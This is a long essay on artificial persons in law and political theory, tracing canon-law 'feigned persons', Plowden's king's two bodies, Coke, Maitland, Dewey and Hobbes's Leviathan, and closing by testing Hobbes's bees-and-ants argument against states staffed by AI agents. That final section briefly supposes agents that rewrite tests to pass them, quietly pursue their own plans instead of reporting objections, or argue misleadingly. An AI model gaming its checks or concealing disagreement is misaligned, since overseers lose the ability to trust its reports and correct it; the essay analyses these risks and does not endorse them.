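# States and corporations as artificial persons, from Hobbes to artificial intelligence

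## What it means to call a state artificial

In law and political theory, an artificial person is a body, such as a state, town or company, that people set up and treat as a single person, able to own property, owe money and make promises in its own name. European lawyers have worked with the idea since the Middle Ages. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave it its best-known form in *Leviathan* (1651), where he described the state as "an artificial man", a giant automaton that people build out of themselves. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that creating such bodies was humanity's first handover of power to machines.

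Public debt shows why people need the idea. On 27 March 2015 the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, George Osborne, announced that the Treasury would redeem its last four undated bonds, which had no fixed repayment date and totalled £382 million. The announcement, *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015), traces some of the bonds to 1853, when William Gladstone, then Chancellor, consolidated stocks of the South Sea Company that the government had taken on after the company collapsed in 1720. It traces others to debts of 1752, which later helped to pay for the Napoleonic and Crimean Wars, the Slavery Abolition Act and the Irish Distress Loan of 1847. Nobody alive in 2015 had borrowed or lent the money of 1752, or elected anyone who did, but the state still owed it.

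"Repayment" is a slightly generous word for this, because Britain was at least in part exchanging old lenders for new ones. In an earlier round, the government paid off £218 million of First World War bonds, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Great Britain Still Has Significant Debt From World War I* reported that it planned to issue new debt at lower interest. The creditors and terms changed while the debtor stayed the same, and it is not obvious who that debtor is.

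In *A Genealogy of the State*, the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner (2013) argues that public debt is owed by the state, a person distinct from rulers and ruled who outlives both. His argument builds on the work of the legal historian F. W. Maitland. Skinner rejects the view that the people owe the debt because they would be unable to pay it if it were large enough. He also rejects the view that the government that borrowed the money owes it, since the debt ought then to lapse when that government falls, but it remains owed.

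The argument that the government is not the debtor seems sound. The argument that the people are not the debtor is weaker, since bankrupts also lack the means to pay but are still debtors. Skinner gives a better reason elsewhere in the essay, that the population changes continually as people are born and die, while the state's obligations remain.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, announced in 1776 that "the season of Fiction is now over", and a sceptic like him could say that "the state owes" is shorthand for a rule that whoever governs Britain must pay these bondholders out of taxes. The rule explains the 2015 case without an extra person, but it has to specify who counts as governing the same Britain, which can be hard. The French revolutionaries of 1789 planned a completely new state and still honoured the old monarchy's debts. *Debt, Corruption, and State Identity* (2021)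 recounts how eighteenth-century writers argued over such cases, with some recommending deliberate default to break the power of the moneyed interests. Skinner's claim that contract law leaves no other way of making sense of these debts is probably too strong, but the sceptic still needs something that continues over time for the rule to apply to, and people call that thing "the state".

### Machine, person, agent

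Calling the state artificial can mean that it is a machine, a person or an agent. Writers, including Hobbes, often conflate these claims, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A machine, in the sense used here, has coordinated parts, each with a set job, that together do something no part does alone. A person is anything to which law or custom attributes acts, rights and duties. Attribution means counting one party's act as another's, as when a soldier's shot counts as an attack by his country. An agent has aims, judges how to reach them, and acts on that judgement.

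A watch, Hobbes's own example of an engine that moves itself by springs and wheels, is clearly a machine. It cannot be sued or inherit money, so it is not a person. The aim of telling the time belongs to the watchmaker and the wearer, not to the watch.

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes explains how a bridge can be a person. The bridge's owners or governors give an overseer authority to see to its maintenance. The overseer can then deal with masons in the bridge's name, and his acts count as the bridge's acts, although the bridge itself does nothing. The bridge cannot give the overseer this authority, so it is not an "author", Hobbes's word for the one who owns what a representative does. Hobbes infers that a bridge can have a representative only where a civil government already exists to back the arrangement.

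Hobbes extends the point to the gods of the ancient world. State-appointed officers spoke for the gods and held goods on their behalf, although Hobbes wrote that "an idol is nothing". A person by fiction therefore needs no mind and need not even exist, as long as somebody has the authority to act in its name.

Suppose five neighbours form a committee to keep a stream clear. They meet, vote, record their decision and turn up with spades, including those who voted to leave the stream alone. The committee has an aim that is not simply what each member wants, and it acts on that aim. It can act as one only if it can reach a decision, which depends largely on its voting rule. In the same chapter Hobbes observes that the voice of the majority must count as the voice of all, that a body with an even number of members can tie and so fall "mute", and that a body in which every member holds a veto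 will often fall mute on the most serious matters.

The law may not recognise the five neighbours as a group. In English law, for instance, an unregistered group of this kind cannot own land or owe money, so a supplier of gravel has to seek payment from the individuals who ordered the gravel. The committee is therefore an agent but not a legal person. It is less clear whether it is also a machine. Any organised group is a machine in the loose sense that it works through coordinated parts. In the stricter sense, in which the parts have set jobs, the neighbours are not a machine, because they can swap tasks or abandon their purpose halfway through a meeting. A committee that only followed its rulebook would be closer to one.

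A modern state is plausibly all three, but evidence for one claim doesn't support the others. The bonds of 2015 support the claim that Britain is a person, but they have no bearing on whether it wants anything.

Scholars disagree about which claim Hobbes was making. The political theorist Sean Fleming argues in *The two faces of personhood* that Hobbes uses "person" in two senses. An estate agent is a person in the sense of a representative who acts, and her client is a person in the sense of the character she represents. Most scholars read Hobbes's state as an actor, or in modern terms a corporate agent, but Fleming thinks it is only ever the character. *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash*, a review of his later book, quotes his conclusion that Hobbesian personhood is "metaphysically thin and fairly innocuous". On that reading, a state can owe a debt from 1752 without having a mind of its own.

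### The basic terms

The state is the hardest to define. In the lecture summary *What is the State?*, Skinner (2016) calls it the agency that wields sovereign power over a particular territory, and adds that one also has to know whose actions count as the state's. In his longer genealogy, he finds that English-speaking writers have never agreed on whose actions those are. Some early seventeenth-century authors used "state" to mean a body of subjects with a monarch as its head. Their opponents used it to mean the people, as the owners of sovereignty. Hobbes and his successors used it to mean a person distinct from both. The usual modern view, which Skinner thinks is impoverished, is that the word refers only to the apparatus of government.

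"Government" is easier to define, as the people and offices that act for the state at a given time. Osborne, for example, was a member of the government when he redeemed debts owed by the state.

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold its own rights and duties. It can own property, owe debts, sue and be sued. Human beings are legal persons, and so are many other things.

A corporation is a body that the law treats as one person distinct from its members. Towns and colleges can be corporations, as can business companies. Countries differ on whether the state is itself a corporation. Maitland (1901), in *The Crown as Corporation*, called the state the greatest of artificial persons, politically speaking, but noted that each legal system decides whether to treat the state, or only its titular head, as an artificial person. English lawyers chose the Crown, which they classed as a "corporation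 sole", a corporation that consists of one office-holder at a time. Maitland thought this a curious freak.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as sending messages or running software. The word "agent" can mislead because in law it means someone who acts on another's behalf, such as an estate agent, and in philosophy it means something with aims. Engineers borrowed the word without settling whether their systems are agents in either sense.

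By late 2026 such systems do some of the work that companies used to give only to staff. In software, the plainest case, a manager gives the system a fault in a program, and it reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and revises its change until it has a correction for someone to review. Other agents answer customers, search records or draft documents. In jobs like these people usually still set the task and answer for the result, but the system can do all the steps in between, which once took a chain of employees.

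### Hobbes and the civil war

Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote *Leviathan* in and around Paris. He had fled there from England in 1640, after one of his political manuscripts put him in disfavour, and he did not return for eleven years. The English Civil War broke out in 1642 between supporters of King Charles I and supporters of Parliament, partly over who or what the state is. Henry Parker, writing for Parliament that year, held that ultimate power lies with the whole body of the people. Royalists held that it lies with the king as the head of that body. According to Skinner, Hobbes rejected both positions. He argued against Parker that people are only a crowd until they have a common ruler, so there was no united body that could have held power before then. He also disagreed with the royalists, holding that lawful rule arises only from the consent of every subject and that even an absolute king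 is therefore only an authorised representative.

To make the case, Hobbes imagined people with no common power over them, a condition later writers call the state of nature. People there are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. They quarrel over gain, out of distrust, and for reputation. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. Nobody farms or builds when somebody else may take the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He admitted that the whole world had never lived like this at one time. As evidence he pointed to what happens to peaceful countries in a civil war, and to the forts and spies that kings keep along their borders.

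People escape this condition by making a covenant, a binding agreement between each person and every other. Each authorises the same man or assembly to act in his name and gives up the right to govern himself, provided that the others do the same. This authorisation makes the crowd one person, which Hobbes calls the commonwealth or state. The sovereign is the man or assembly that represents this person and decides for it.

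Later readers found two consequences of this hard to accept. The sovereign makes no promise to his subjects, so he cannot break one. And since every subject is an author of whatever the sovereign does, no subject can accuse him of injustice. But the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect his subjects.

The introduction to *Leviathan* names man as both the material of the artificial man and its maker. The rest of the tradition made the same assumption and had little reason to state it, because there was nothing else to build a state from. The officials, soldiers, clerks and employees who did the work of states and corporations were human beings, but that can no longer be safely assumed for every post.

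The question for the whole tradition is which of its conclusions about artificial persons still hold when some or all of their members are AI systems. Some seem unaffected. Britain would owe its bondholders the same sum if software calculated the interest and sent the payments. Others seem to depend on what human beings are like. Hobbes's people make their covenant because they fear death and want a comfortable life. Even afterwards, Hobbes allows, a subject may disobey an order to kill himself, and a soldier may in many cases refuse to fight, for instance if he sends a capable substitute. It is hard to see how any of that would apply to a member with no life to lose, unless its designers had given it a motive similar to fear. If the overseer of the bridge is a program, somebody must still be the author of what it does, and it is unclear whether that is the bridge's owners, the firm that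 built the program or nobody.

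## How medieval lawyers made groups into persons

Medieval Europe was full of groups that outlived their members: towns, guilds, universities, monasteries, and the chapters of clergy who ran cathedrals. Take a chapter of twelve canons that owns a farm. Over forty years all twelve die and others take their places. If the farm had belonged to the twelve men, their families might have claimed shares in it, and the tenants would have had new landlords whenever a canon died. A mason with an unpaid bill had to know whether to sue the chapter or the canons who had hired him, some of them now dead. Courts wanted the parties to a lawsuit to swear that they were acting in good faith, but a chapter could not physically take an oath. If the chapter cheated a neighbour, a bishop who punished it might also punish a canon who had voted against the fraud.

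Roman lawyers called such a body a *universitas*, a whole made up of many people. It could hold common property and have an agent act for it in court, but they did not explain what sort of thing it was. The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, cites Maitland's admission that no Roman text directly calls the *universitas* a person, let alone a feigned one. Canon lawyers, who worked on the law of the Church, took that step.

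### Innocent IV and the feigned person

Sinibaldo Fieschi, a trained lawyer, became Pope Innocent IV in 1243 and wrote a long commentary on the Church's main lawbook. In discussing oaths, he reasoned that the law treats a college as one imagined person in its corporate business, so one member may properly swear for all. Lawyers came to call this imagined person a *persona ficta*. The Latin verb behind *ficta*, *fingere*, can mean to make as well as to pretend, and the English jurist Frederick Pollock, whom Dewey cites, preferred the first sense.

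Excommunication, which shuts a Christian out of the sacraments, was the harder problem. Dewey, relying on the German legal historian Otto von Gierke, reports Innocent's view that a chapter cannot be excommunicated because "chapter" is a legal name for something with neither a body nor a will. Other canonists added that it had no soul. This fitted the philosophy of the time, since Thomas Aquinas defined a person as an individual substance of a rational kind, which a group of clergymen is not.

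Dewey was suspicious of the motive. A chapter itself would hardly feel the penalty, so the sentence had to fall on each member, who would feel it. He thought it "hardly a coincidence" that the pope who taught this was a strong defender of papal supremacy over kings. But a ruling that Innocent issued as pope in the 1240s does not fit this suspicion well. In it he forbade judges to excommunicate a whole college or *universitas*, because innocent members might suffer, and told them to sentence only the members whose guilt was established. This rule would have protected the canon who voted against the fraud.

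Gierke called Innocent the father of the dogma that legal persons are purely fictitious. Dewey repeated this but allowed that it might not be literally correct, and later scholars have openly doubted it. A 1952 article is titled *Innozenz IV., Vater der Fiktionstheorie?* ("Innocent IV, father of the fiction theory?"). The texts seem to support a narrower claim, that Innocent treated a college as one person to settle how it swears oaths and who should be punished for its crimes. He could do this without holding that the college was unreal or that it existed only by a ruler's permission. Not all canonists agreed that a group could do no wrong. A generation earlier, Johannes Teutonicus had taught that a corporation can commit a crime, though it seldom does, and that the Church may then punish both the corporation and its members.

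The fourteenth-century Italian jurist Bartolus of Sassoferrato explained the theory more exactly, using the example of a university. He wrote that a university is in reality nothing but its scholars, but by a fiction of law it is one person distinct from them, since it would still be the same university if all the scholars left and others came. He said the same of a people whose members had all died and been replaced. A fictional person of this kind needs somebody to act for it, and in a city Bartolus gave that job to the council, which represented the whole people.

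His pupil Baldus de Ubaldis applied the idea to monarchy. He distinguished the king as a man from the royal "dignity", or office, which does not die, and called the man the instrument through which the lasting public person acts. A king's promise could then bind his successor, because the office had made it.

### The king's two bodies

Medieval writers also had a religious way of thinking about groups that did not depend on fiction. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz traced the phrase "mystical body" from theology into politics in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957). The phrase first meant the consecrated bread of the Mass. After about 1150 writers began to use it for the Church as an organised society, and by 1200 theologians were contrasting Christ's own body with this collective one. Jurists then applied the phrase to kingdoms. Lucas de Penna wrote that the prince is the head of the realm and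 the realm is the body of the prince.

Kantorowicz insisted that the state of around 1300 was not a "fictitious person", because nobody yet thought of it as existing apart from its members. The image of the state as a body also implied that its members had duties. A pamphlet of 1296, probably by one of the French king's lawyers, compared anyone who refused to support king and kingdom to a half-paralysed limb. A lawyer would probably not have said that about Innocent's college. Kantorowicz still thought legal fiction was a bold idea. Menzinger's *Theological or Legal Fiction?* recounts his later argument that medieval thought broke free of nature when canon lawyers credited the pope with the power to create something from nothing.

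In England, a dispute about a lease brought the two ideas together. Edward VI, who became king at nine and died at fifteen, had leased out some land of the Duchy of Lancaster. In 1561 Elizabeth I, his half-sister and successor, wanted to know whether she could cancel the lease because he had been under age. An ordinary landowner under twenty-one could make a lease, but he or his heir could later cancel it.

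The land belonged to the Duchy of Lancaster, whose estates were settled on the king and his heirs separately from those of the Crown. Henry IV had been heir to the house of Lancaster before he took the throne in 1399. So there was a respectable argument that Edward had owned the land as a private person, like any duke, and that his being a child therefore mattered.

Edmund Plowden, who published a report of the case in 1571, gives the lawyers' answer. The king has a natural body, which can be young, ill or foolish, and a "body politic", made up of policy and government, which is "utterly void of Infancy, and old Age". His acts in his body politic are therefore valid whatever the state of his natural body. That argument would have been enough for Crown land, but the Duchy required a further one. The lawyers accepted that Edward might hold the Duchy's land in his natural body, but argued that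 the two bodies were joined in one person and could not be divided. They said the greater body draws the lesser to itself and "wipes away every imperfection" in it. The land Edward held privately therefore took on the quality of his public capacity, and the lease was valid.

The result was sensible, since tenants had to be able to rely on a document that the king had granted. But the judges could have reached it more simply by ruling that a king's grants are valid at any age. Haywood (2024), in *A Legal, Constitutional, and Historical Defence of the Stewart Succession*, shows Plowden using the same reasoning in the winter of 1566–67 on behalf of Mary, Queen of Scots. Her opponents said that foreigners could not inherit property in England, and that Mary, born in Scotland, could not inherit the throne. Plowden replied that foreign birth, like childhood, belonged to the natural body, and that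 a personal disability of this kind does not affect the descent of the Crown.

Plowden's "body politic" has two meanings, as the University of Oregon's *Ernst Kantorowicz and the medieval political concept of the "King's Two Bodies"* points out. One is an immortal body that passes from each monarch to the next, which is why lawyers spoke of the king's "demise", meaning a transfer, instead of his death. The other is the whole community, with the king as head and his subjects as members. A king can have the immortal body as his own, in addition to his natural one, but he is only part of the community. According to *The king's two bodies and the Crown a corporation sole* (2021), Plowden's theory gradually displaced a medieval idea of the Crown as a corporation of many people.

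In 1642 Parliament used the doctrine against a living king. The Lords and Commons declared on 27 May that the king was the fountain of justice, but that he dispensed it through his courts and ministers, who had to do their duty even if he forbade them in person. They added that judgments given against his will were still his. On this basis Parliament raised an army in the name of "King and Parliament", which fought Charles I's troops at Edgehill in October, with the king himself present.

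In its declaration, Parliament kept the idea of the king's two capacities but dropped the argument that had decided the Lancaster case, that the two could not be separated. Earlier lawyers had seen the danger in separating them. Maitland quotes the judge Sir Edward Coke's report of Calvin's Case (1608), which condemned as a "damnable and damned opinion" the view that subjects owe allegiance to the king's office and not to the mortal man. Parliament had a point, since an office with legal limits is not the same as the wishes of whoever holds it. But it said much less about who decides when the king no longer speaks for his office, and in practice it made that decision itself.

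### Coke on bodies without souls

Thomas Sutton obtained a royal charter in 1611 to found a hospital (an almshouse) and a school at the Charterhouse in London. He died that December, and his heir at law claimed the property. One objection was that no working hospital existed when Sutton conveyed the land, so there was nobody to receive it. In the Case of Sutton's Hospital (1612), the judges upheld the gift.

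Coke explained in his report why a corporation can own property before it has a building or residents. A corporation is "invisible, immortal, and rests only in intendment and consideration of the law" ("intendment" means roughly the law's understanding). It cannot commit treason, and no one can outlaw or excommunicate it, since corporations "have no souls". It also cannot swear fealty to a lord because, as Lapham's Quarterly quotes the report, "an invisible body cannot be in person". Innocent had used the feigned person to let a college swear through one of its members, whereas Coke used the corporation's invisibility to excuse it from an oath that a landholder had to take in person.

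Oxford Law Blogs (2022) calls this account memorable but partial, because Coke was a governor of the hospital as well as a judge in the case. It also argues that people of the time saw corporations as forms of government and so expected them to serve public purposes. On that view, Coke's line about souls described a legal incapacity, though people have often quoted it as if it excused corporations from moral duties.

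Coke also divided persons into natural and artificial, and classed both kings and parish priests as artificial persons of a kind called corporations sole. Lawyers applied the idea to priests first. A parish had land to support its priest, and lawyers wanted to say who owned it between one priest's death and the next one's arrival, so they tried treating the priest as a corporation in his own right. Maitland thought this had failed even for priests, since the ownership still lapsed whenever one died. He thought extending the idea to the king, who was thereby "parsonified", was worse.

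His evidence is practical. If the king had really had an undying legal body, his death would have interrupted nothing. But lawsuits stopped and had to begin again, until Parliament removed the consequences one at a time, and at Victoria's accession in 1837 renewing every military commission still caused "great inconvenience". George III needed an Act of Parliament before he could own land as a private man, which is roughly what follows from the Lancaster reasoning if a king's private capacity is always absorbed into his public one. Another case concerned the estates of Lord Derwentwater, a rebel of 1715, whose tenants by custom paid a fine when their lord died. The estates passed to the king, who in law never died, so in 1738 Parliament enacted that the tenants should pay as if he did.

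To test whether an office is a separate person from the man who holds it, Maitland asked whether the Postmaster-General could be tried for stealing the Postmaster-General's goods. He saw no reason to believe in two persons until the courts had said yes to some question like that. He preferred to return to the other meaning in Plowden and treat the Crown as a corporation of very many people with the king at its head. Parliament had already come close to saying so about money. Kings had poor credit after one of them closed the Exchequer and ruined the goldsmiths who had lent to him, and by 1786 a statute recorded that "the Publick stands indebted" to the East India Company for more than four million pounds.

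### Fiction, grant and group will

By the nineteenth century the question had become one of theory and, in Germany, of legislation. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading scholar of Roman law, held that only human beings are really persons and that a corporate body is a *persona ficta*, a fictitious person. Gierke, a champion of Germanic law, argued against him while the country was drafting its civil code. In Maitland's summary, Gierke's corporate body is "a living organism and a real person", with members and a will of its own. On this view, the law recognises such a person, much as it recognises a newborn child, rather than creating it.

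A third theory, the "concession" theory, is often confused with the fiction theory. According to this theory, a group has only the legal powers the state has granted it. Dewey connects it with the rise of national states, whose rulers saw guilds, communes and religious orders as rivals. The concession theory concerns where a group's powers come from, so someone can accept it and still think that groups are real.

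Gierke's view is attractive because groups do things their members could not do alone. The English jurist A. V. Dicey wrote that when people bind themselves to act together for a common purpose, they create a body that differs from the individuals in it "by the very nature of things". Dewey agreed but asked why this should affect legal personality. He noted that families are a problem for the theory, because a family is about as united in feeling and will as a group can be, yet the law does not make it a person. Charitable foundations are also hard for the theory to explain, since the people they exist for have no say in them.

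The fiction theory has a different weakness: it sets no limits on what a judge can imagine. The American lawyer Arthur Machen observed that a judge who can imagine that a corporation is a person can also imagine that it has a mind. American courts came to treat business corporations as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects persons against state governments, and according to Dewey they gave these "fictitious" bodies the natural rights of individuals. The same bodies could plead that they were fictitious when someone tried to hold them to a moral obligation. Innocent's judges could reach every canon in a chapter, but a company's scattered shareholders are much harder to reach.

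Dewey concluded that "person" means what the law makes it mean. Nobody thinks a dry wine has the properties of dry solids. When an illegitimate child was called the son of nobody in common law, this meant that he lacked certain rights, not that he had no biological parents. Likewise, calling a corporation a person implies only the rights and duties that the courts give it. Dewey supported this with the history of trade unions. Some lawyers called unions persons to make them liable for damages, and others to raise their standing against outside control. Some denied that unions were persons in order to break up collective bargaining, and others in order to protect union funds.

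This seems right to me as an account of the arguments, though not quite complete as a definition. Dewey explained that trees are not legal persons because a tree behaves the same whether or not it has rights. But a newborn baby also behaves the same either way, and it can inherit a house. The baby's rights change how other people behave, and a tree's rights would do the same if the law gave it a guardian, as would the rights of Hobbes's bridge once it has an overseer.

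### A college with nobody left in it

Suppose plague kills every fellow of a small college in one week. The college owns a farm and owes a mason for a new roof, and its statutes allow only fellows to elect new fellows.

On the fiction theory, the college can survive the death of all its fellows, because the farm belonged to the college as a person, not to the fellows. Bartolus said the same of a people who all die and are replaced. The college still owns the farm, but no one is left to act for it or elect new fellows, so someone outside, such as a bishop or the king, has to appoint them. In an emergency, then, the fiction theory relies on the concession theory, under which the public authority decides the outcome. Because the fiction theory makes the person's existence independent of its living members, lawyers today can also argue about companies that have no human members.

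Gierke's theory gives the clearest answer, though perhaps the least convenient one. If a group's reality lies in its common life and will, the group dies when all its members do, and new fellows would be founding a new college in the old buildings. His defenders could reply that the college's purpose persists in its statutes and customs. That is plausible, but a purpose written in statutes is not the will of a living group, and it is close to what Savigny would have called a fiction.

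A corporation sole has only one member, so it loses its whole membership in every generation. The throne avoids a gap because an heir succeeds at once, but a parish priest has no such heir, so his death leaves one. Maitland raised the same problem about the Postmaster-General, asking what became of the country's post offices when he died.

Legal systems have disagreed about whether a corporation survives the death of all its members. William Blackstone, describing English law in the 1760s, listed this among the ways a corporation ends. Its land then went back to the giver or his heirs, and its debts were extinguished, so the mason would have got nothing. The body Coke called "immortal" therefore lasted only as long as somebody kept filling the places. The Catholic Church's code of 1983 treats such bodies as perpetual by nature, and they end only if the authorities suppress them or they have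 been inactive for a hundred years. A business company can survive the death of its shareholders because their shares pass to their estates. When the two shareholders of an Australian company, who were also its only directors, died in a road accident in the 1960s, a Queensland court let their personal representatives meet to appoint new directors.

Dewey's approach handles the plague case best because it lets a court answer each question separately. The court could have the mason paid out of the farm's rents and let the founder's heirs argue with the bishop over what remained, without first deciding whether the college still existed. Blackstone's rule went wrong because it settled every other question by concluding that the corporation no longer existed. But the mason still has to name someone in his claim, and until somebody appoints new fellows or a receiver, he can name only the college.

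## Hobbes's state as a machine made of men

The fiction theory allowed a college to exist after its last fellow had died, but it did not explain how a college could act. Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by asking how a body of many people comes to move. His *Introduction* defines life as a motion of limbs that begins in some principal part inside. A watch fits that definition, so Hobbes saw no reason to deny that it has an artificial life. He also compared the living body to a machine, with the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. If animals are already engines of a kind, people can build one too, and the greatest they have built is the state, which they made larger and stronger than themselves for their own protection.

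### The parts of the artificial man

Hobbes calls sovereignty the soul of the artificial man because it gives life and motion to the whole body. The word is surprising from Hobbes, who lists "immaterial substances" in chapter 5 among the phrases that mean nothing. Here it means a source of motion, like the spring in a watch, and can hardly mean an immaterial spirit.

Magistrates and other officers are the joints of Hobbes's state. In chapter 23, *Of the Publique Ministers of Soveraign Power*, he defines such an officer as someone the sovereign employs with authority to represent the commonwealth in a particular matter. Reward and punishment are the nerves, which fasten each joint to the sovereign and move it to do its duty. A tax collector collects because he wants his salary and fears prison. Hobbes has just compared nerves to strings, so he probably had in mind cords that pull on a limb,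 not wires that carry messages.

Hobbes compares the members' wealth to the body's strength and the people's safety to its business. Concord is health, sedition is sickness and civil war is death. He defines life as motion, and in a civil war officers take orders from two places, so the body no longer moves as one, even if most of its people are still alive. The covenants that first joined the parts resemble God's words at the creation, "let us make man".

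Two items on Hobbes's list sound like parts of a mind. Counsellors are the state's memory, and equity and laws are its "artificial reason and will". Whether his machine thinks depends largely on what he meant by these comparisons.

### The picture on the title page

The 1651 edition included an engraving by the French artist Abraham Bosse, in which Hobbes's artificial man rises behind a range of hills. He wears a crown and holds a sword in one hand and a bishop's staff in the other. Above him is a line from the Book of Job, which says that no power on earth compares with him. Several hundred small people fill his trunk and arms, their backs to the viewer and their faces towards his. Small panels below pair the weapons of the state with those of the Church: a castle with a church, a crown with a mitre, a cannon with the thunderbolt of excommunication. The giant holds both kinds of power, as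 Hobbes thought a single sovereign should.

The giant's head is an ordinary man's head, with no small people in it. This matches the text, where the subjects supply the strength and one man or assembly decides. It is weak evidence by itself, since Bosse had to draw some face, and an assembly would have been hard to draw as a head. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, cautions that nobody has ever seen or touched such a creature, as one can touch a watch or a robot. The mathematician Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, sees the same picture in a claimed mathematical proof of September 2026, whose title page names the company OpenAI as the sole author of work done by some ten thousand AI agents.

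### Reason as reckoning

In chapter 5, *Of Reason and Science*, Hobbes says that reason is "nothing but reckoning", the adding and subtracting of the consequences of names. Logicians add two names to make a statement, and two statements to make a syllogism. Lawyers add laws to facts to find whether somebody did wrong. If a by-law forbids carts on a bridge after dark, and a carter crossed at midnight, the sum is that he broke the by-law. On this account, a machine that could handle words as a calculator handles numbers would be reasoning. This might suggest that the state, an automaton with laws for its reason, is such a machine.

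The same chapter gives reasons to resist this conclusion. Even the best reckoners make mistakes, Hobbes says, and an account is not correct merely because many people have approved it. When two people dispute a sum and neither gives way, they can accept an arbitrator's verdict, fight or leave the matter unsettled. People who demand that "right reason" decide usually mean their own reason. Hobbes compares them to a card player who, once trumps are fixed, wants whatever suit he holds most of to count as trumps.

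The arbitrator may be no better at arithmetic than the disputants. He is useful because they have agreed in advance to accept his answer, and the sovereign settles disputes in the same way for a whole country. Suppose two villages quarrel over whether their boundary follows the old or the new course of a river. Even if a judge picks the wrong one, the quarrel is over and both villages can plant their fields. Runciman infers that Hobbes designed the state to work whether clever people or fools ran it, as long as somebody was in charge. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, whom Gamburd quotes, later thought the machine would end up as a "technically neutral" mechanism of command, whose truth and justice lay in its technical perfection.

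Hobbes thought that disputes about law, like disputes about sums, needed a judge to settle them. Coke, the judge who had called corporations invisible and immortal, held that law is an artificial perfection of reason, which lawyers acquire by long study. In chapter 26, *Of Civill Lawes*, Hobbes replies that study can confirm errors as well as remove them, and that people who study equally hard still disagree. He says law comes instead from the reason of "this our Artificiall Man the Common-wealth". Since he holds that the commonwealth can act only through its representative, the sovereign, its reason is the sovereign's.

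In chapter 25, *Of Counsell*, Hobbes says that counsellors serve the state in place of memory and "mental discourse", his term for a train of thought. He considers it very important that counsellors often have interests of their own, unlike the things a man sees and hears. He therefore advises rulers to hear counsellors one at a time, when they can interrupt and question them. In an assembly, some speak for applause, others vote with the most eloquent speaker for fear of seeming slow, and their passions inflame one another like burning sticks laid together.

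Hobbes compares rulers to tennis players. The ruler who consults able advisers separately does best, like a player with good partners, each in his proper place. The ruler who relies only on his own judgement does next best, like a player with no partner. The ruler who can act only when a majority of his council agrees does worst, like a player pushed to the ball in a wheelbarrow by people who disagree about where it should go. Good advice can therefore make a government wiser, but only if one person makes the final judgement.

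### Did Hobbes foresee an artificial mind?

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which Runciman quotes, the historian of science George Dyson argued that Hobbes's state reproduces the functions of a human brain by uniting many people into one. Dyson called it "a diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", closer to the computing he saw arriving with the twenty-first century than to the self-contained digital machines of the twentieth. Runciman takes this to mean an artificial neural network, a system of many simple connected units that together produce results no single unit could.

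Runciman replies that Hobbes never describes the state as a thinking machine, any more than he believes that a watch thinks. The state acts through the coordination of its parts, which makes it far stronger than any of its members but no cleverer. Hobbes also tended to think that groups were stupider than the people in them, and living through a civil war had given him some reason to think so.

This reply goes slightly too far, because Hobbes does give his artificial man a memory, a reason and a will. But in later chapters he attributes these to the counsellors and the sovereign, and nothing in his account shows the state reaching a thought that none of these people had. Chapter 5 also excludes metaphors from strict reasoning. Although the *Introduction* itself relies on a metaphor, this rule is a good reason not to base a theory of mind on its list of organs.

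Dyson is probably wrong about Hobbes, then, though he may be closer to the truth about states. A modern finance ministry combines the work of hundreds of specialists into a forecast that none of them could have made alone, and one could argue that the structure adds some intelligence of its own. Hobbes's case for the state does not need this, because a government with no forecasters could still settle the boundary between the two villages.

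### Bees, ants and AI agents

If groups are so bad at agreeing, it is puzzling that bees and ants live together peacefully although each follows only its own judgement and appetites. Hobbes raises this objection himself in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, noting that Aristotle had classed them as political creatures. He gives six reasons why human beings can't do the same. All six concern what the members of the group are like, so they also offer a way to ask whether a state whose members were AI agents would need a common power over them.

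Hobbes begins by saying that men, unlike bees, compete for honour, which leads to envy, hatred and finally war. A program that processes benefit claims has no family name to defend and gains nothing from a higher title. But developers train such programs on human writing, which is full of rivalry, and can also train them by making them compete. Whether an agent tries to outdo its colleagues therefore depends on how it was trained. It also depends on whom it works for, since the agents of two rival firms would compete even if neither was disposed to rivalry.

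Hobbes wrote that among bees the private good is the same as the common good, so a bee that serves itself also serves the hive, but that men take pleasure in comparing themselves with others and enjoy only what puts them ahead. AI agents could be more like the bees, because ten thousand copies of a system with a single task need not have any private interests. This depends on training, since developers reward what they can measure, and an agent that is rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests. A hive's good is also the good of its bees, whereas a state is supposed to serve its human subjects, so its agents could cooperate perfectly and still do those subjects no good.

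Hobbes's argument from reason still applies when the members are AI agents instead of people. He argued that bees cannot reason and so see no fault in how the hive is run, whereas many people think they could govern better than their rulers, and their attempts at reform end in civil war. AI agents do reason, in Hobbes's sense of reckoning, and employers use them to find faults in code, accounts and plans. Two agents that have read different files may well reach opposite conclusions about the same budget. Training can influence whether an agent that thinks a plan is mistaken reports its objection or quietly follows a plan of its own.

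Hobbes's point about speech probably applies more strongly to AI agents than to people. He wrote that bees have some use of voice but lack the "art of words" by which some men make good look like evil and evil like good. Current agents are built on language and can write a fluent case for either side of most questions in seconds. Training may make an agent less willing to mislead, but it cannot easily remove the skill without also removing what makes the agent useful. If agents replaced most officials, their arguments would also reach the human officials who remained.

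The reason that seems not to apply to AI agents is the one about taking offence. Hobbes distinguishes injury, or wrong, from mere damage. He says that bees cannot tell them apart, so they have no quarrel with their fellows as long as they are comfortable, whereas men are most troublesome when comfortable, because that is when they like to show off their wisdom and control those who govern. An AI agent can draw the distinction, for example by identifying which of two losses resulted from a breach of contract. But to be offended on its own account it would have to care about its own rights or standing, and there is no good evidence that present systems do. Idleness is not much of a danger either, since an agent with no task is usually not running.

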